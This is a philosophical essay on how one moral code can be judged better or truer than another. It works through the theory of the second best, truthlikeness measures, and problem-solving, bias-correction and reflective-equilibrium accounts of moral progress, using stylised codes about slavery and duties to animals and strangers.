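When a reformer cannot reach the ideal, copying as many of its features as she can is an unreliable strategy. The reason is a result that the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved in 1956, known as *the theorem of the second best*. The best outcome in an economy requires several conditions to hold together. If one of them cannot hold, then in general it is no longer best to satisfy the others, and satisfying more of them can make things worse.

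For example, suppose a factory makes a chemical for $2 a tonne, and each tonne does $5 of damage to people downstream. At a price of *p* dollars, buyers want 12 − *p* tonnes. Ideally, producers would compete and pay for the damage. The price would then be $7, and buyers would take 5 tonnes. But suppose the factory has no competitors and pays nothing for the damage. Its most profitable price is also $7, so it still sells 5 tonnes, because the monopoly reduces output by as much as the free pollution increases it.

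If a reformer breaks up the monopoly but can't make anyone pay for the damage, competition pushes the price down to $2 and sales rise to 10 tonnes. The market becomes more like the ideal, but the chemical's value to its buyers, minus the cost of production and the damage, falls from $12.50 to zero.

This theorem is about economic efficiency, but similar things can happen with justice. Valentini notes that in a racially prejudiced society, fair equality of opportunity may well require affirmative action, while in a society without prejudice the same policies would violate it. If the prejudiced society abolished affirmative action, it would resemble the ideal more closely but be less just.

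Moral codes can have the same problem. Suppose people wrongly believe that foreigners' interests count for little and that they must never intervene abroad, even to stop a massacre. If they correct only the second belief, they may intervene with little concern for the foreigners who get hurt. Their code now contains one more truth, but it may be worse to live by. So a reformer can't assume that each true principle she adds will improve how people act.

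### Searching without a map

Reformers who cannot see the whole landscape may still find a way off a low peak. The reformer at 7 is stuck because she considers only one change at a time. Someone who combines two changes might move straight from 7 to 10, as the court reformers could by changing the judge's role and adding the lawyers at the same time. Different people notice different combinations, so a group may find improvements that each member would miss alone. Societies that try different arrangements can also learn from one another's results without each repeating every failure.

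*Rugged landscapes*, a computer simulation study of health services, gives this idea some support. Small cycles of local trials worked well by themselves when the parts of a problem interacted little, but as the interactions increased, a mixture of local trials and established, evidence-based interventions performed best. However, the simulation had a fixed measure of success, which a society that disagrees about justice lacks. According to the *Introduction to Symposium on Gerald Gaus' The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2017), diverse societies may see more of the possible arrangements but disagree about what they should be looking for. An experiment may show how a new law affects wages or crime, but people who weigh liberty and equality differently may still disagree about whether the law was an improvement.

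Reformers could also look for a position from which many good futures remain reachable. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill uses *viatopia* to mean "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". He says we can often recognise a good intermediate position without knowing the destination. A teenager who doesn't know what to do with her life can still know that a good education will keep her options open, and travellers lost in the wilderness can know to climb to higher ground to see the terrain.

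MacAskill opposes aiming at a detailed utopia, because earlier generations were confident about perfect societies that now look dystopian. He also thinks solving the most urgent problems one by one is not enough, because this gives too little help in setting priorities and may sacrifice long-term prospects for quick gains. He is concerned about the arrival of artificial intelligence far more capable than people, because he thinks some decisions made then could set the course of the future indefinitely. He provisionally suggests that a viatopia would have material abundance, scientific knowledge, little risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. It would also encourage people to reflect on their values, and arrange public debate so that better arguments win over time.

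Code C could be part of such a position. A society that adopts C and continues to debate its duties to animals and strangers can later move to D or E. If it instead put D into a constitution that nobody could amend, it could never move to E, even if it came to think E was better.

MacAskill's proposal still relies partly on an ideal, since he defines a viatopia by its prospects of leading to a near-best future. If there are several incompatible ideals, a society might be on track for one but not another. Wealth and technology help societies reach terrible futures as well as good ones. The proposal therefore depends heavily on people's ability to recognise better arguments and better values, the same ability they use to rank C above B.

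Keeping options open is not always good, either. A society that abolishes slavery should want to make it hard to bring back, and a general preference for open options gives it no reason to. It could close that option with some confidence if every moral standard it takes seriously ranks C above B. It would have no such justification for permanently choosing D over E.

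## Can a moral view be close to a truth nobody has stated?

Suppose there is exactly one complete and correct moral code, and nobody knows what it is. The claim that code C is truer than code B is easiest to defend in this case, because there is a correct code for C to be closer to. But anyone who makes the claim still has to explain what "closer" means when both codes may contain mistakes, and how anyone could tell which is closer without knowing the correct code.

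Philosophers of science have worked on this problem since the 1960s. They call closeness to the whole truth *truthlikeness*, or verisimilitude, and they accept that a false claim can be quite close. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) introduces the idea with the number of planets in the solar system, which is eight. The answer "nine" is wrong, but much less wrong than "nine billion". Among true answers, "between seven and nine" is closer to the whole truth than "zero or more". A false answer can even be closer than a true one. For example, "nine" is arguably a better guide than "either more or fewer than nine", even though only the second is true.

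Truthlikeness is therefore different from probability. Answering "zero or more" to a question about how many things there are is certain to be true and almost useless. A moral code consisting only of the statement that slavery either is or is not wrong could never be mistaken, but nobody would call it close to the moral truth.

The idea matters most to people who believe that inquiry aims at truth, that it makes progress, and that all our theories so far are probably false. These beliefs are consistent only if some false theories are closer to the truth than others. Many people similarly believe that there is a moral truth, that abolishing slavery brought people's views closer to it, and that every moral code so far, including C, probably gets something wrong.

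### Popper's definition

Karl Popper, the philosopher best known for arguing that science advances by refuting its theories, proposed the first definition of truthlikeness in 1963. He counted everything that follows logically from a theory as part of it. He called the true consequences its *truth content* and the false ones its *falsity content*. In the version given by Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (2)* (2025), theory X is at least as close to the truth as theory Y if it meets two conditions:

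- Every true consequence of Y is also a consequence of X.
- Every false consequence of X is also a consequence of Y.

X is *closer* than Y if, in addition, X has a true consequence that Y lacks, or Y has a false consequence that X lacks.

This works well for theories that contain no mistakes. If slavery is wrong and people have duties to animals, someone who asserts both is closer to the truth than someone who asserts only the first, and we can make this comparison without measuring anything.

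The definition fails for theories that contain mistakes. In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, under Popper's definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than another. Oddie and Cevolani (2022), in *Why Popper’s definition of truthlikeness fails*, give the proof in two halves. Let X and Y be false theories. Since X is false, it has at least one false consequence, *f*.

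Suppose first that X has a true consequence, *t*, that Y lacks.

1. X entails both *t* and *f*, so it entails "*t* and *f*".
2. "*t* and *f*" is false, because *f* is false.
3. Y does not entail "*t* and *f*", because it would then entail *t*.
4. So X has a false consequence that Y lacks, which breaks Popper's second condition.

Now suppose instead that Y has a false consequence, *g*, that X lacks.

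1. "If *f* then *g*" is true. Logicians count such a statement as false only when its first part is true and its second part false, and *f* is false.
2. Y entails "if *f* then *g*", because it entails *g*.
3. X does not entail it. X already entails *f*, so it would then entail *g* as well.
4. So Y has a true consequence that X lacks, which breaks Popper's first condition.

One moral view could be closer to the truth than another only by containing a truth the other lacks or by avoiding a falsehood the other contains, and either advantage brings a disadvantage.

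The moral codes C and D show how this happens. Suppose people have duties both to animals and to distant strangers. C denies both duties, while D denies only the duties to strangers. D corrects one of C's mistakes, so it ought to be closer to the truth. But D entails "there are duties to animals and none to distant strangers", which is false and does not follow from C. And C entails "if there are no duties to distant strangers, there are none to animals", which does not follow from D and which logicians count as true because its "if" clause is false. D is therefore no closer to the truth than C by Popper's definition.

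This makes the definition almost useless for comparing moral codes. If B is wrong about foreigners, C can be closer to the truth than B only if C contains no mistakes, and few people would claim that for any code.

Popper considered comparing theories by their true consequences alone. But then adding any claim to a false theory would bring it closer to the truth. In the encyclopedia's example, "there are nine planets, and all of them are made of green cheese" would be closer than "there are nine planets". By the same measure, a reformer who knew that C contained a mistake could improve it by adding permission to beat left-handed people.

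Popper eventually gave up on defining verisimilitude but kept using the idea. In a preface published in 1983 he wrote that "a formal definition of verisimilitude is not needed for talking sensibly about it". Mapping Ignorance calls his reaction disappointing, but Johansson (2016), in *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness*, thinks Popper was right. Johansson points out that travellers form opinions about which countries are richer or more corrupt without an index. Social scientists later built indices, but they still need the rough idea to argue about which index is best. For example, the United Nations Development Programme replaced national product per head with an index that also counts life expectancy and education.

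This is a good defence of the claim that "C is closer to the truth than B" is meaningful. It helps less with D and E, where people have no rough judgements to rely on. Johansson also says that his notion makes sense only on the correspondence theory of truth, which holds that a statement is true when it matches a fact. So only someone who believes in moral facts can use his notion to compare moral codes.

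### Counting mistakes

In the 1970s, Tichý and Risto Hilpinen independently suggested a different approach, which was to ask how similar the world would be to the actual one if a theory were true. Graham Oddie and Ilkka Niiniluoto then developed it. In Tichý's example, a day's weather can be hot or cold, rainy or dry, and windy or still, which gives eight possibilities. A description's distance from the truth is the number of mistakes it contains. If the day is in fact hot, rainy and windy, "cold, rainy and windy" has a distance of one and "cold, dry and still" has a distance of three.

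Philosophers have rarely applied these measures to ethics. Popper came fairly close in a 1962 addendum to *The Open Society and Its Enemies*. According to Critical Rationalism's *Facts, Standards and Truth* (2013), he argued there that people can get nearer the truth without having a test for it, and that they learn about moral standards partly by trial and error. But he also thought that people who adopt a standard, such as a set of traffic rules, may be said to create it, whereas adopting a hypothesis does not create a fact. If moral standards are like traffic rules in this way, it is hard to see what they could be close to. Some work on moral progress avoids the idea of closeness altogether. *Towards a new epistemology of moral progress* (2017) holds that a successful theory of progress must not depict moral beliefs as corresponding better and better to timeless facts.

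Someone who does believe in an unknown moral truth can adapt Tichý's example by replacing the weather with three moral propositions:

- Slavery is wrong.
- There are duties to animals.
- There are duties to distant strangers.

Each view can be written as three digits, with a 1 for each proposition it accepts and a 0 for each it rejects. C is 100, D is 110, E is 101, and a view that accepts all three is 111. A view's closeness to the truth is the share of the three propositions that it gets right. If the truth is 111, D and E each score 2/3 and C scores 1/3. D is therefore closer to the truth than C even though both are false, which is impossible under Popper's definition.

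A and B both permit some slavery and include neither of the other duties, so both are 000. They tie, although B is clearly the better code. We could separate them by splitting the first proposition into one about enslaving citizens and one about enslaving foreigners. But slavery would then make up two of the four propositions instead of one of three, which would also change the other scores.

Codes that leave questions open are harder to score. Suppose the truth is 111 and a code forbids slavery but takes no position on animals or strangers. It is compatible with 111, 110, 101 and 100, which contain 0, 1, 1 and 2 mistakes. D contains exactly one mistake. Which is closer depends on how we combine the four numbers:

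- If we take their average, the silent code is one mistake from the truth and ties with D.
- Hilpinen compared best cases and worst cases. The silent code has the better best case (0 mistakes against 1) and D has the better worst case (1 against 2), so he would rank neither above the other.
- Niiniluoto averaged the smallest number with the sum of all of them. This gives 2 for the silent code and 1 for D, so D is closer.

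These measures give three different answers to the moral question of whether it is better to stay silent about two issues or to be right about one and wrong about the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports little consensus on which approach to truthlikeness is best.

Learning something true can also take a person further from the truth. Suppose someone thinks morality either protects all human beings and no animals (101) or is an illusion and protects nobody (000). She then hears a sound argument that if there are duties to distant strangers, there are duties to animals too. This rules out 101, so she concludes that morality is an illusion. If the truth is 111, the views she considers possible have gone from an average of two mistakes to three.

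### Estimating closeness

Critics of truthlikeness have argued that it is useless in practice, because we can't find out what is close to the truth without knowing the truth, and once we know the truth we don't need to know what is close to it. Niiniluoto replies that we can estimate closeness without knowing the truth. For example, we can't see how biased a coin is, but we can make a good estimate after enough tosses.

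He takes each candidate for the truth, asks how close a view would be if that candidate were correct, and averages the answers according to how probable the candidates are. For a view V, candidate truths T₁, T₂ and so on, and evidence *e*, the formula is:

**Expected truthlikeness of V = Σ TL(V | Tᵢ) × P(Tᵢ | e)**

Here TL(V | Tᵢ) is how close V would be to the truth if Tᵢ were the truth, P(Tᵢ | *e*) is the probability of Tᵢ given the evidence, and Σ means adding up the results for all the candidates.

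Suppose someone is sure that slavery is wrong but less sure about the rest. She gives a probability of 0.5 to 111, 0.3 to 110 and 0.2 to 100. The views then score as follows:

| View | If the truth is 111 (0.5) | If the truth is 110 (0.3) | If the truth is 100 (0.2) | Expected truthlikeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.77 |
| D (110) | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.77 |
| C (100) | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.57 |
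| E (101) | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.57 |

111 is more likely than D to be exactly right, but they tie because D is never wrong about more than one proposition, while 111 is wrong about two if the truth is 100. E ties with C although she gives E no chance of being exactly right.

If she becomes slightly less confident in 111, D scores higher. With probabilities of 0.4 for 111, 0.3 for 110 and 0.3 for 100, D still scores 0.77 but 111 falls to 0.70. She should then expect D to be closest to the truth, even though 111 is the most likely to be completely correct. How she should act also depends on how much is at stake if a view is wrong, which the scores don't measure.

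A quicker way to calculate a view's expected score is to average the probabilities that it is right about each proposition. She originally estimated a probability of 1 that slavery is wrong, 0.8 that there are duties to animals, and 0.5 that there are duties to distant strangers. D's expected score is therefore (1 + 0.8 + 0.5) / 3, or 0.77. D ties with 111 because they differ only about strangers, and she gives each answer to that question a probability of 0.5.

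So if two views differ about only one proposition, the view with the more probable answer has the higher expected score. C has a higher expected score than 000 as long as slavery is more likely to be wrong than not. A person can therefore judge that C is closer to a truth nobody has stated without any idea of what the rest of that truth is like. But the formula adds little in such cases, because the result depends mostly on how probable the person judges each moral proposition to be.

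### Changing the basic propositions

Miller raised an objection that threatens even the easy comparisons. The number of mistakes in a view depends on which propositions we count, and we can describe the same views with a different list. He made the point about the weather, but it applies equally to the moral codes. Suppose we replace the original list with this one:

- There are duties to distant strangers.
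- Slaves and strangers stand or fall together. In other words, slavery is wrong if and only if there are duties to distant strangers.
- Animals and strangers stand or fall together. In other words, there are duties to animals if and only if there are duties to distant strangers.

A view's answers to either list determine its answers to the other. If the truth is 111, all three new statements are true. D gets all of them wrong, because it condemns slavery and recognises duties to animals but denies duties to strangers. The view 000 gets only the first wrong, because it treats slaves, animals and strangers alike by protecting none of them.

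| View | Mistakes on the original list | Mistakes on the new list |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | 0 | 0 |
| D (110) | 1 | 3 |
| C (100) | 2 | 2 |
| 000 | 3 | 1 |

The order of the three false views has reversed, and the one that permits slavery is now closest to the truth. Expected truthlikeness has the same problem. With the original probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, both 111 and 000 score 0.57 on the new list, and no view scores higher. A view that permits slavery therefore ties for the highest score, even though all three candidate truths condemn slavery.

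Logic alone gives no reason to prefer either list. We built the new list out of the old one, but that doesn't make the new list more artificial, because we could equally do the reverse. For example, "Slavery is wrong" is true exactly when the first two new statements are both true or both false.

One serious reply is that some propositions are more basic than others. The philosopher David Armstrong held that, in physics, we learn from developed science which properties are genuine. Ethics has no comparable science, and the new list is less strange in ethics than a similar list would be for the weather. Nobody thinks "hot if and only if rainy" describes a basic feature of a day, but a moral philosopher could well think that treating like cases alike is more basic than any particular duty. The last two statements on the new list are close to that idea.

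Another reply, from Tichý and Oddie, is that the two lists do not describe the same possibilities. On this account, a possibility is partly defined by which other possibilities are next to it. On the original list, 111 and 110 are neighbours because they differ in one answer, but on the new list they differ in all three. This removes the contradiction, but it leaves people who use different lists with no common measure of distance, so one group could be close to the truth and the other far from it on what seems to be the same evidence. This is a serious loss for someone who wanted to say that C is closer to the truth than B, and not just by her own way of counting.

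However, changing the list never changes which statements are true. She can still call C truer than B on the one question where they conflict, without counting anything, as with the two maps that differ over a bridge. Only the claim that C is closer to the *whole* moral truth depends on the list.

### Some mistakes matter more

Even if everyone agreed on the original list, counting all its propositions equally would be odd. If the truth is 111, a code that recognises duties to animals and strangers but permits slavery (011) scores 2/3, the same as D and E. Most people would think it much further from the truth than D or E.

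We can fix this by giving slavery more weight. If it counts for 0.8 of the total and the other two propositions for 0.1 each, 011 scores 0.2 while D and E score 0.9. But nothing in the theory of truthlikeness requires these weights. We choose them because we already think that permitting slavery is a terrible mistake, which is a moral judgement.

Someone with different moral views could choose weights that favour a code permitting slavery. Suppose she gives animals a weight of 0.5 and slavery and strangers 0.25 each, and keeps the original probabilities. C then has an expected score of 0.475 and 011 has 0.525. Her measure therefore ranks 011, which permits slavery, as closer to the truth than C, which forbids it, even though she is certain that slavery is wrong.

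A defender of truthlikeness could say that how false a code is should be kept separate from how bad its mistakes are. The weights then need not reflect moral importance. But most people who rank moral codes want to know which code makes the worse mistakes, and closeness to the truth would no longer measure that.

Some comparisons do not depend on the weights. If slavery is wrong, C gets everything right that 000 does, and slavery as well, so it scores higher under any weights that count slavery at all. The weights matter when each code is right about something the other gets wrong. If the truth is 111, whether D or E is closer depends only on whether animals or strangers count for more.

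### A truth missing from the list

Expected truthlikeness also depends on probabilities, and it is unclear where the probabilities of moral views should come from. Everyone can count how often a coin lands heads, but the evidence on moral questions consists largely of arguments and intuitions, and people disagree about how much weight these deserve. Critical Rationalism quotes Popper's view that we have something like an intellectual intuition that convinces us we see the truth. He thought this intuition was in a way indispensable but that it "often leads us astray in the most dangerous manner".

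The candidates may also leave out the correct view. In the example, the person spread all her probability over 111, 110 and 100. Suppose she now sets aside 0.3 for views she has not considered and reduces the other probabilities in proportion. The probability of duties to animals is then at least 0.56, from the listed candidates, and at most 0.86, if every unlisted view also supports such duties. D therefore still has a higher expected score than C. But the probability of duties to distant strangers could be between 0.35 and 0.65, so she can no longer say whether D or 111 has the higher expected score.

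This calculation assumes that the unknown truth answers the same questions, which it might not. Perhaps the correct morality is mainly about character and includes no duties like those on the list, or perhaps what people owe to animals varies so much from case to case that neither "yes" nor "no" is right. The share of correct answers would then be undefined, and she would need another way to say how close D was to the truth.

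## How can one moral view be shown to improve on another?

Estimating how close a code is to the moral truth requires a list of possible truths, and the correct one may be missing from the list. Some philosophers avoid the list by examining how people move from one moral view to another. They ask whether the new view solves a problem that the old one left unsolved, whether people reached it by removing a known source of error, or whether it fits better with the rest of what they believe. None of these tests requires comparison with a perfect code. Critics reply that these tests all still depend on moral assumptions, which a defender of the old view could reject.

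### Solving a problem

Engineers have improved transport without aiming at a perfect transport system. Motor vehicles let people travel further and faster but caused collisions, which led to traffic signals and driving lessons. Kitcher (2012), in *Précis of The Ethical Project*, argues that ethics is a social technology that develops in a similar way. He measures its progress by how well it solves problems instead of by how close it comes to a goal.

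Kitcher thinks the original problem arose because our ancestors lived in mixed groups, as chimpanzees and bonobos do. Living this way takes *psychological altruism*, adjusting one's wishes to what one takes another's wishes to be, and not for the sake of a later reward. But apes do this unreliably. They ignore the wishes of rival coalitions, or of anyone when the reward is tempting, and then spend a long time grooming one another to restore the peace. Kitcher calls these lapses *altruism failures* and suggests that people invented the first moral rules to prevent them. Those rules probably required people to share food and not to start fights. He admits that the evidence is too thin to show that ethics began like this, and claims only that it could have.

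On this account, a change in ethics is progress if it helps ethics fulfil its functions better. Kitcher defines ethical truth in terms of progress, rather than the reverse. The step from B to C is clearly progress. B allows citizens to ignore the wishes of the foreigners they own, and C does not, so C prevents a large class of altruism failures that B permits. We can see this without knowing which failures C still permits.

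Kitcher's main historical example is John Woolman, an eighteenth-century Quaker in colonial America. Woolman's employer asked him to draw up a contract for the sale of an enslaved woman. He did so but felt uneasy, and over the following months he discussed his doubts with other Quakers and argued with defenders of slavery. He then spent most of his life campaigning against it. Kitcher contrasts him with Wilhelm Röntgen, who discovered X-rays when he saw a screen glow. Kitcher finds no comparable moral fact that Woolman could have observed and that thousands of people who handled similar contracts missed. Kitcher thinks Woolman's achievement was to start a conversation and keep it going until people accepted that ignoring a slave's wishes was an altruism failure.

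Amanda Roth defends a related view, that ethical progress consists in resolving problems and need not bring anyone nearer to an ethical truth. Rahel Jaeggi, in *Progress and Regression*, puts more weight on how people respond to a problem. According to Fuerstein's *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony* (2025), she holds that a society progresses when it changes by learning from experience and regresses when it shields itself from experience. For example, same-sex marriage came with a broader understanding of what marriage is for, including goods other than having children. If slaves revolt in a society with code B, the citizens learn something if they ask why and conclude that they drew the boundary of freedom in the wrong place, but they regress if they ban all discussion of the revolt.

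### Whose problem is it?

The citizens of B might agree that the revolt was a problem and conclude that they need stronger chains. They would also say that they had learned this from experience. Fuerstein raises this difficulty for Jaeggi when he asks how we can tell the problems of the oppressed from those of their oppressors.

Fuerstein's own example is immigration. Supporters of Donald Trump in the United States and of the AfD party in Germany say experience has taught them that mass immigration weakens social unity. Fuerstein thinks they are badly mistaken, but he would explain the mistake by saying that they are wrong about the facts and about morality, not by pointing to how they formed their beliefs. Correcting the facts might not end the dispute either. Someone can accept, for example, that traditional gender roles are a social convention and still think that people live better by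 them.

Kitcher's test has the same difficulty, because many of Woolman's contemporaries denied that ignoring a slave's wishes was an altruism failure. A second difficulty is that the functions of ethics can conflict. Kitcher thinks the early rules protected equality, and that the division of labour later gave ethics a second function, helping people develop their talents. A defender of B could say that slave labour serves the second function by giving citizens the leisure to write plays and study the stars. Kitcher accepts that progress can involve losses, but he does not count every gain as progress. He says people have to deliberate about which combinations of gains and losses are better, and he proposes giving priority to equality.

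In *Deus Ex Machina*, O'Connor, Fulton and colleagues agree with Kitcher that ethical progress is better understood as improving an existing state than as approaching a fixed endpoint. But they object that his history of ethics gives him no reason to favour equality when the functions of ethics conflict. Kitcher defends his proposal on the grounds that its parts fit together and that it continues an old practice. They reply that the parts of many unpleasant codes also fit together, and that a practice's age does not show that people ought to continue it. They suspect that Kitcher found some of his own values in the history of ethics and then gave them special authority because they were there.

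The history is also open to dispute. O'Connor and colleagues think the original function of ethics was probably broader, something like helping people to coordinate. Braddock and Rosenberg (2012), in *Reconstruction in Moral Philosophy?*, argue that our ancestors needed norms long before Kitcher's suggested date of about 50,000 years ago, because they had to teach children to make tools, share childcare, and tell the truth often enough for language to develop. This matters for B and C. If the function of ethics is to prevent altruism failures, C fulfils it better. If the function is coordination, a slave society where everybody knows what to expect might fulfil it quite well. It would be strange if the case against slavery depended on what people did in the Stone Age. Even if Kitcher is right about the history, Braddock and Rosenberg point out, we can still ask whether remedying altruism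 failures is morally good.

Kitcher has since said more about how people should deliberate. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress*, a 2023 article in *Inquiry*, lists his three conditions for an ideal conversation: everyone the decision might affect takes part, they all have the best available information, and they treat one another with sympathy and as equals. The foreigners whom B permits people to enslave would take part, and it is hard to imagine them endorsing B. But the condition that participants treat one another as equals already rules out much of what B's defenders believe.

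The conversation can also fail when the victims don't complain. Kitcher describes communities in which some people accept that certain ways of life are not for them, and his main example is the position of women. Enslaved foreigners who had come to believe that slavery was their proper place might not object either. Kitcher proposes that societies periodically review their restrictions, even when nobody has challenged them. That is sensible, but the reviewers would need a way to recognise an unjustified restriction without relying on complaints.

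All these replies bring in a moral value, usually equality. Fuerstein thinks it is better to do this openly, as the American philosopher John Dewey did. For Dewey, a society improves when its members become more satisfied with it on reflection, after informed discussion in which they sympathise with one another as equals. This standard clearly counts against slavery and the subjection of women. It also supports the claim that Sweden does better than Pakistan on gender equality, but Jaeggi wants to avoid dividing societies into pioneers and stragglers. Fuerstein concludes that any theory strong enough to give plausible answers within one society will also support unwelcome comparisons between societies. He calls this "weak hegemony" but adds that such judgements do not by themselves justify coercion.

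However, a test can assume a moral value without assuming a moral ideal. Fuerstein grants that the values Jaeggi needs may fall well short of a complete picture of a good society. Circularity undermines a test only if the test assumes the point in dispute. Someone who defends B already accepts that it is wrong to enslave a citizen, and if we ask her why, she will probably mention what slavery does to the citizen. We can then ask her why the same treatment is acceptable when the victim is a foreigner. This argument uses a value she already holds, so it would not work on someone who denied that anybody's suffering mattered. O'Connor and colleagues accept that no theory of progress will persuade a person whose values are that different.

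### Removing a source of error

In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2023) asks how we can tell whether a change in social norms is progress without assuming the answer we prefer. She proposes that we evaluate the process that produced the change. If people changed their norms because they corrected a bias or learned from an *experiment in living*, meaning a practical trial of a different way of life, we have some reason to think that the new norms are better. She illustrates both methods with the abolition of slavery, and she wants to do so without assuming, even in part, that slavery is wrong.

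In the 1780s British ships carried more enslaved Africans across the Atlantic than those of any other nation. Opponents of the trade then organised petitions with hundreds of thousands of signatures, and many households stopped buying sugar grown by slaves. Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his own freedom, published an account of his life in 1789. Parliament banned the trade in 1807. In 1833, the year after colonial forces crushed a large slave revolt in Jamaica, it passed a law to end slavery in most of the empire. The law gave slave owners £20 million in compensation and the slaves nothing. Most of them had to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838.

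Much of this campaign consisted of getting people to hear evidence they had been able to ignore. The planters profited from slavery and had influence in Parliament, while the slaves had no vote and could seldom testify against white people in colonial courts. Anderson thinks such differences in power distort moral beliefs in ways that argument alone rarely corrects. Anderson (2015) concludes that traditional philosophical arguments for abolition in the United States, including appeals to the Golden Rule, largely failed against biases rooted in racism and inequality. Appeals to the Golden Rule could fail in a society with code B too, because citizens can sincerely treat others as they would wish to be treated while assuming that "others" means other citizens.

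The step from B to C passes Anderson's test if support for B falls when citizens hear from foreigners and when slave owners lose their control over the discussion. We can call the owners biased without assuming that slavery is wrong, on the principle that people are unreliable judges of matters in which they have a large stake. The citizens of B presumably accept this principle already, since they would not let a man judge his own lawsuit.

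A defender of B could reply that the slaves have a stake as well. They do, which is a good reason not to let either side's verdict settle the question. But the slaves also know what it is like to be a slave, and their testimony about that can still count as evidence despite their interest in freedom.

Showing that people hold a belief because they profit from it does not show that the belief is false. If citizens support B only because they profit from slavery, their support is no evidence for B, but B may still be correct. The test gives us a reason to prefer C only if support for C remains after we have looked for biases on that side too. Some claims of bias also beg the question. Anyone who calls the preference for fellow citizens *itself* a bias has assumed that citizenship makes no moral difference to whom one may enslave, which is what B's defenders deny.

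Experiments in living provide a different kind of evidence. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, studies Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, which all had to try out some system of free labour after slavery ended. The results still needed interpreting. In Jamaica, many freed people left the plantations to farm small plots of their own, and sugar production fell. Planters could see this as proof that the experiment had failed, and families with their own land could see it as proof of success. Anderson argues that experiments are more likely to correct moral biases when everyone affected helps to design and interpret them, and that the freed people's disputes over the terms of their work shaped society's understanding of freedom. Their participation prevents the planters from choosing the measure of success alone, although the interpretation still involves values.

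The case for C would be stronger if many societies had independently corrected their biases and abolished slavery as a result. The historian Christopher Brown doubts that anything like this happened. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he argued that people had questioned slavery in many civilisations, and slaves had sometimes attacked it, but that no lasting and successful movement opposed it before the British one. Much of the later agreement among nations spread from this single source, so we can't treat it as many separate confirmations. This doesn't mean that abolition was a mistake, because people may make a genuine discovery only once.

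### Fitting judgements and principles together

People can also test a moral view against the rest of their beliefs. They start with judgements about particular cases and look for a principle that would explain them. When the principle conflicts with some of the judgements, they revise one or the other, and they continue until the two agree. John Rawls called the result *reflective equilibrium*. *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (Beisbart and Brun, 2024) traces the method to Nelson Goodman, who proposed it earlier as a way of justifying rules of inference.

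The description is vague about when to revise a judgement and when to revise the principle. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, replaced it with a model that a computer can run. The model starts with a set of sentences, the logical relations between them, and the sentences that a person initially accepts, which are her *commitments*. A *theory* is a smaller set of sentences that she uses to systematise them. The computer alternates between choosing the best theory for her current commitments and choosing the best commitments given that theory. It scores each combination on three things:

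- **Account:** how well the theory agrees with her current commitments.
- **Faithfulness:** how much of what she initially accepted she still accepts.
- **Systematicity:** how much the theory covers with how few principles.

These three can conflict. A person who never changes her mind is perfectly faithful to her initial beliefs but may have no theory that fits them, and a very simple theory may conflict with half of what she believes. The model therefore weights the three and adds them up.

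In a simplified example about slavery, Livia and Marcus live in a society with code B, but their judgements about foreigners are not quite consistent with it. They consider two rules, "nobody may own a slave" and "only citizens are protected from slavery".

| Is it wrong to enslave this person? | Livia | Marcus | Nobody may own a slave | Only citizens are protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A citizen at home | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
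| A citizen captured abroad | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A visiting foreign merchant | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A foreigner raised in the city | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A foreign prisoner of war | No | No | Yes | No |

Suppose a combination earns 2 points for each case in which the person's current judgement agrees with the rule and 1 point for each starting judgement she keeps. It loses 3 points for each exception added to the rule.

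Livia first looks for a rule. "Nobody may own a slave" agrees with four of her judgements and scores 8 points. "Only citizens are protected" agrees with three and scores 6. With an exception for prisoners of war, the first rule would agree with all five judgements but score only 10 − 3 = 7, so she chooses it without the exception. She then reconsiders the prisoner. If she decides that enslaving him is wrong too, she gains 2 points for agreement and loses 1 for faithfulness, so she changes her mind. Her judgements now match the rule exactly, and no further change would improve her score. She has moved from B to C without comparing either with an ideal.

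The process must stop eventually because neither kind of step lowers the total score and there are only finitely many combinations of rules and judgements. DebateLab@KIT's *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, a summary of the full model, reports that the full model also always reaches a fixed point, where the theory and the commitments stop changing.

But the fixed point need not be the best combination. Suppose an exception costs 1.5 points instead of 3. Livia's rule with an exception for prisoners now earns 8.5 points at the first step, which beats 8, so she chooses it. It already agrees with all her judgements, so she stops with a total of 13.5. Dropping the exception and changing her mind about the prisoner at the same time would have given her 14. She is stuck on a low peak for the same reason as the reformer who accepts only immediate improvements.

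### Coherent but monstrous

Marcus starts with the same judgements as Livia, except about the foreigner raised in the city. For him, "only citizens are protected" earns 8 points and "nobody may own a slave" earns 6, so he chooses the first. He had thought it wrong to enslave the visiting merchant, but now changes his mind because the rule permits it. He ends with 14 points, as Livia does, but his moral view is worse than when he started.

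Beisbart and colleagues conclude that adjusting commitments and theory to each other can improve a person's commitments, as supporters of the method have claimed. It improved Livia's commitments, but it made Marcus a more consistent supporter of slavery. O'Connor and colleagues object similarly to relying on coherence. They point out that we don't regard the end of slavery as progress because it made people's moral views more coherent, and that we would still call it progress if it had made those views less coherent.

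Different starting points also make agreement difficult. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built another model, in which each person in a community is certain to reach an equilibrium. They found it surprisingly hard to get the community to settle on a small number of equilibria, even with many constraints on how people deliberated, so the members could all finish reasoning and still disagree.

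Defenders of reflective equilibrium, such as Baumberger and Brun in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding*, reply that the method requires more than agreement between a person's commitments and her theory. One further requirement is faithfulness, which stops people from making their views coherent by discarding most of them. But faithfulness doesn't help with Marcus, who kept four of his five starting judgements.

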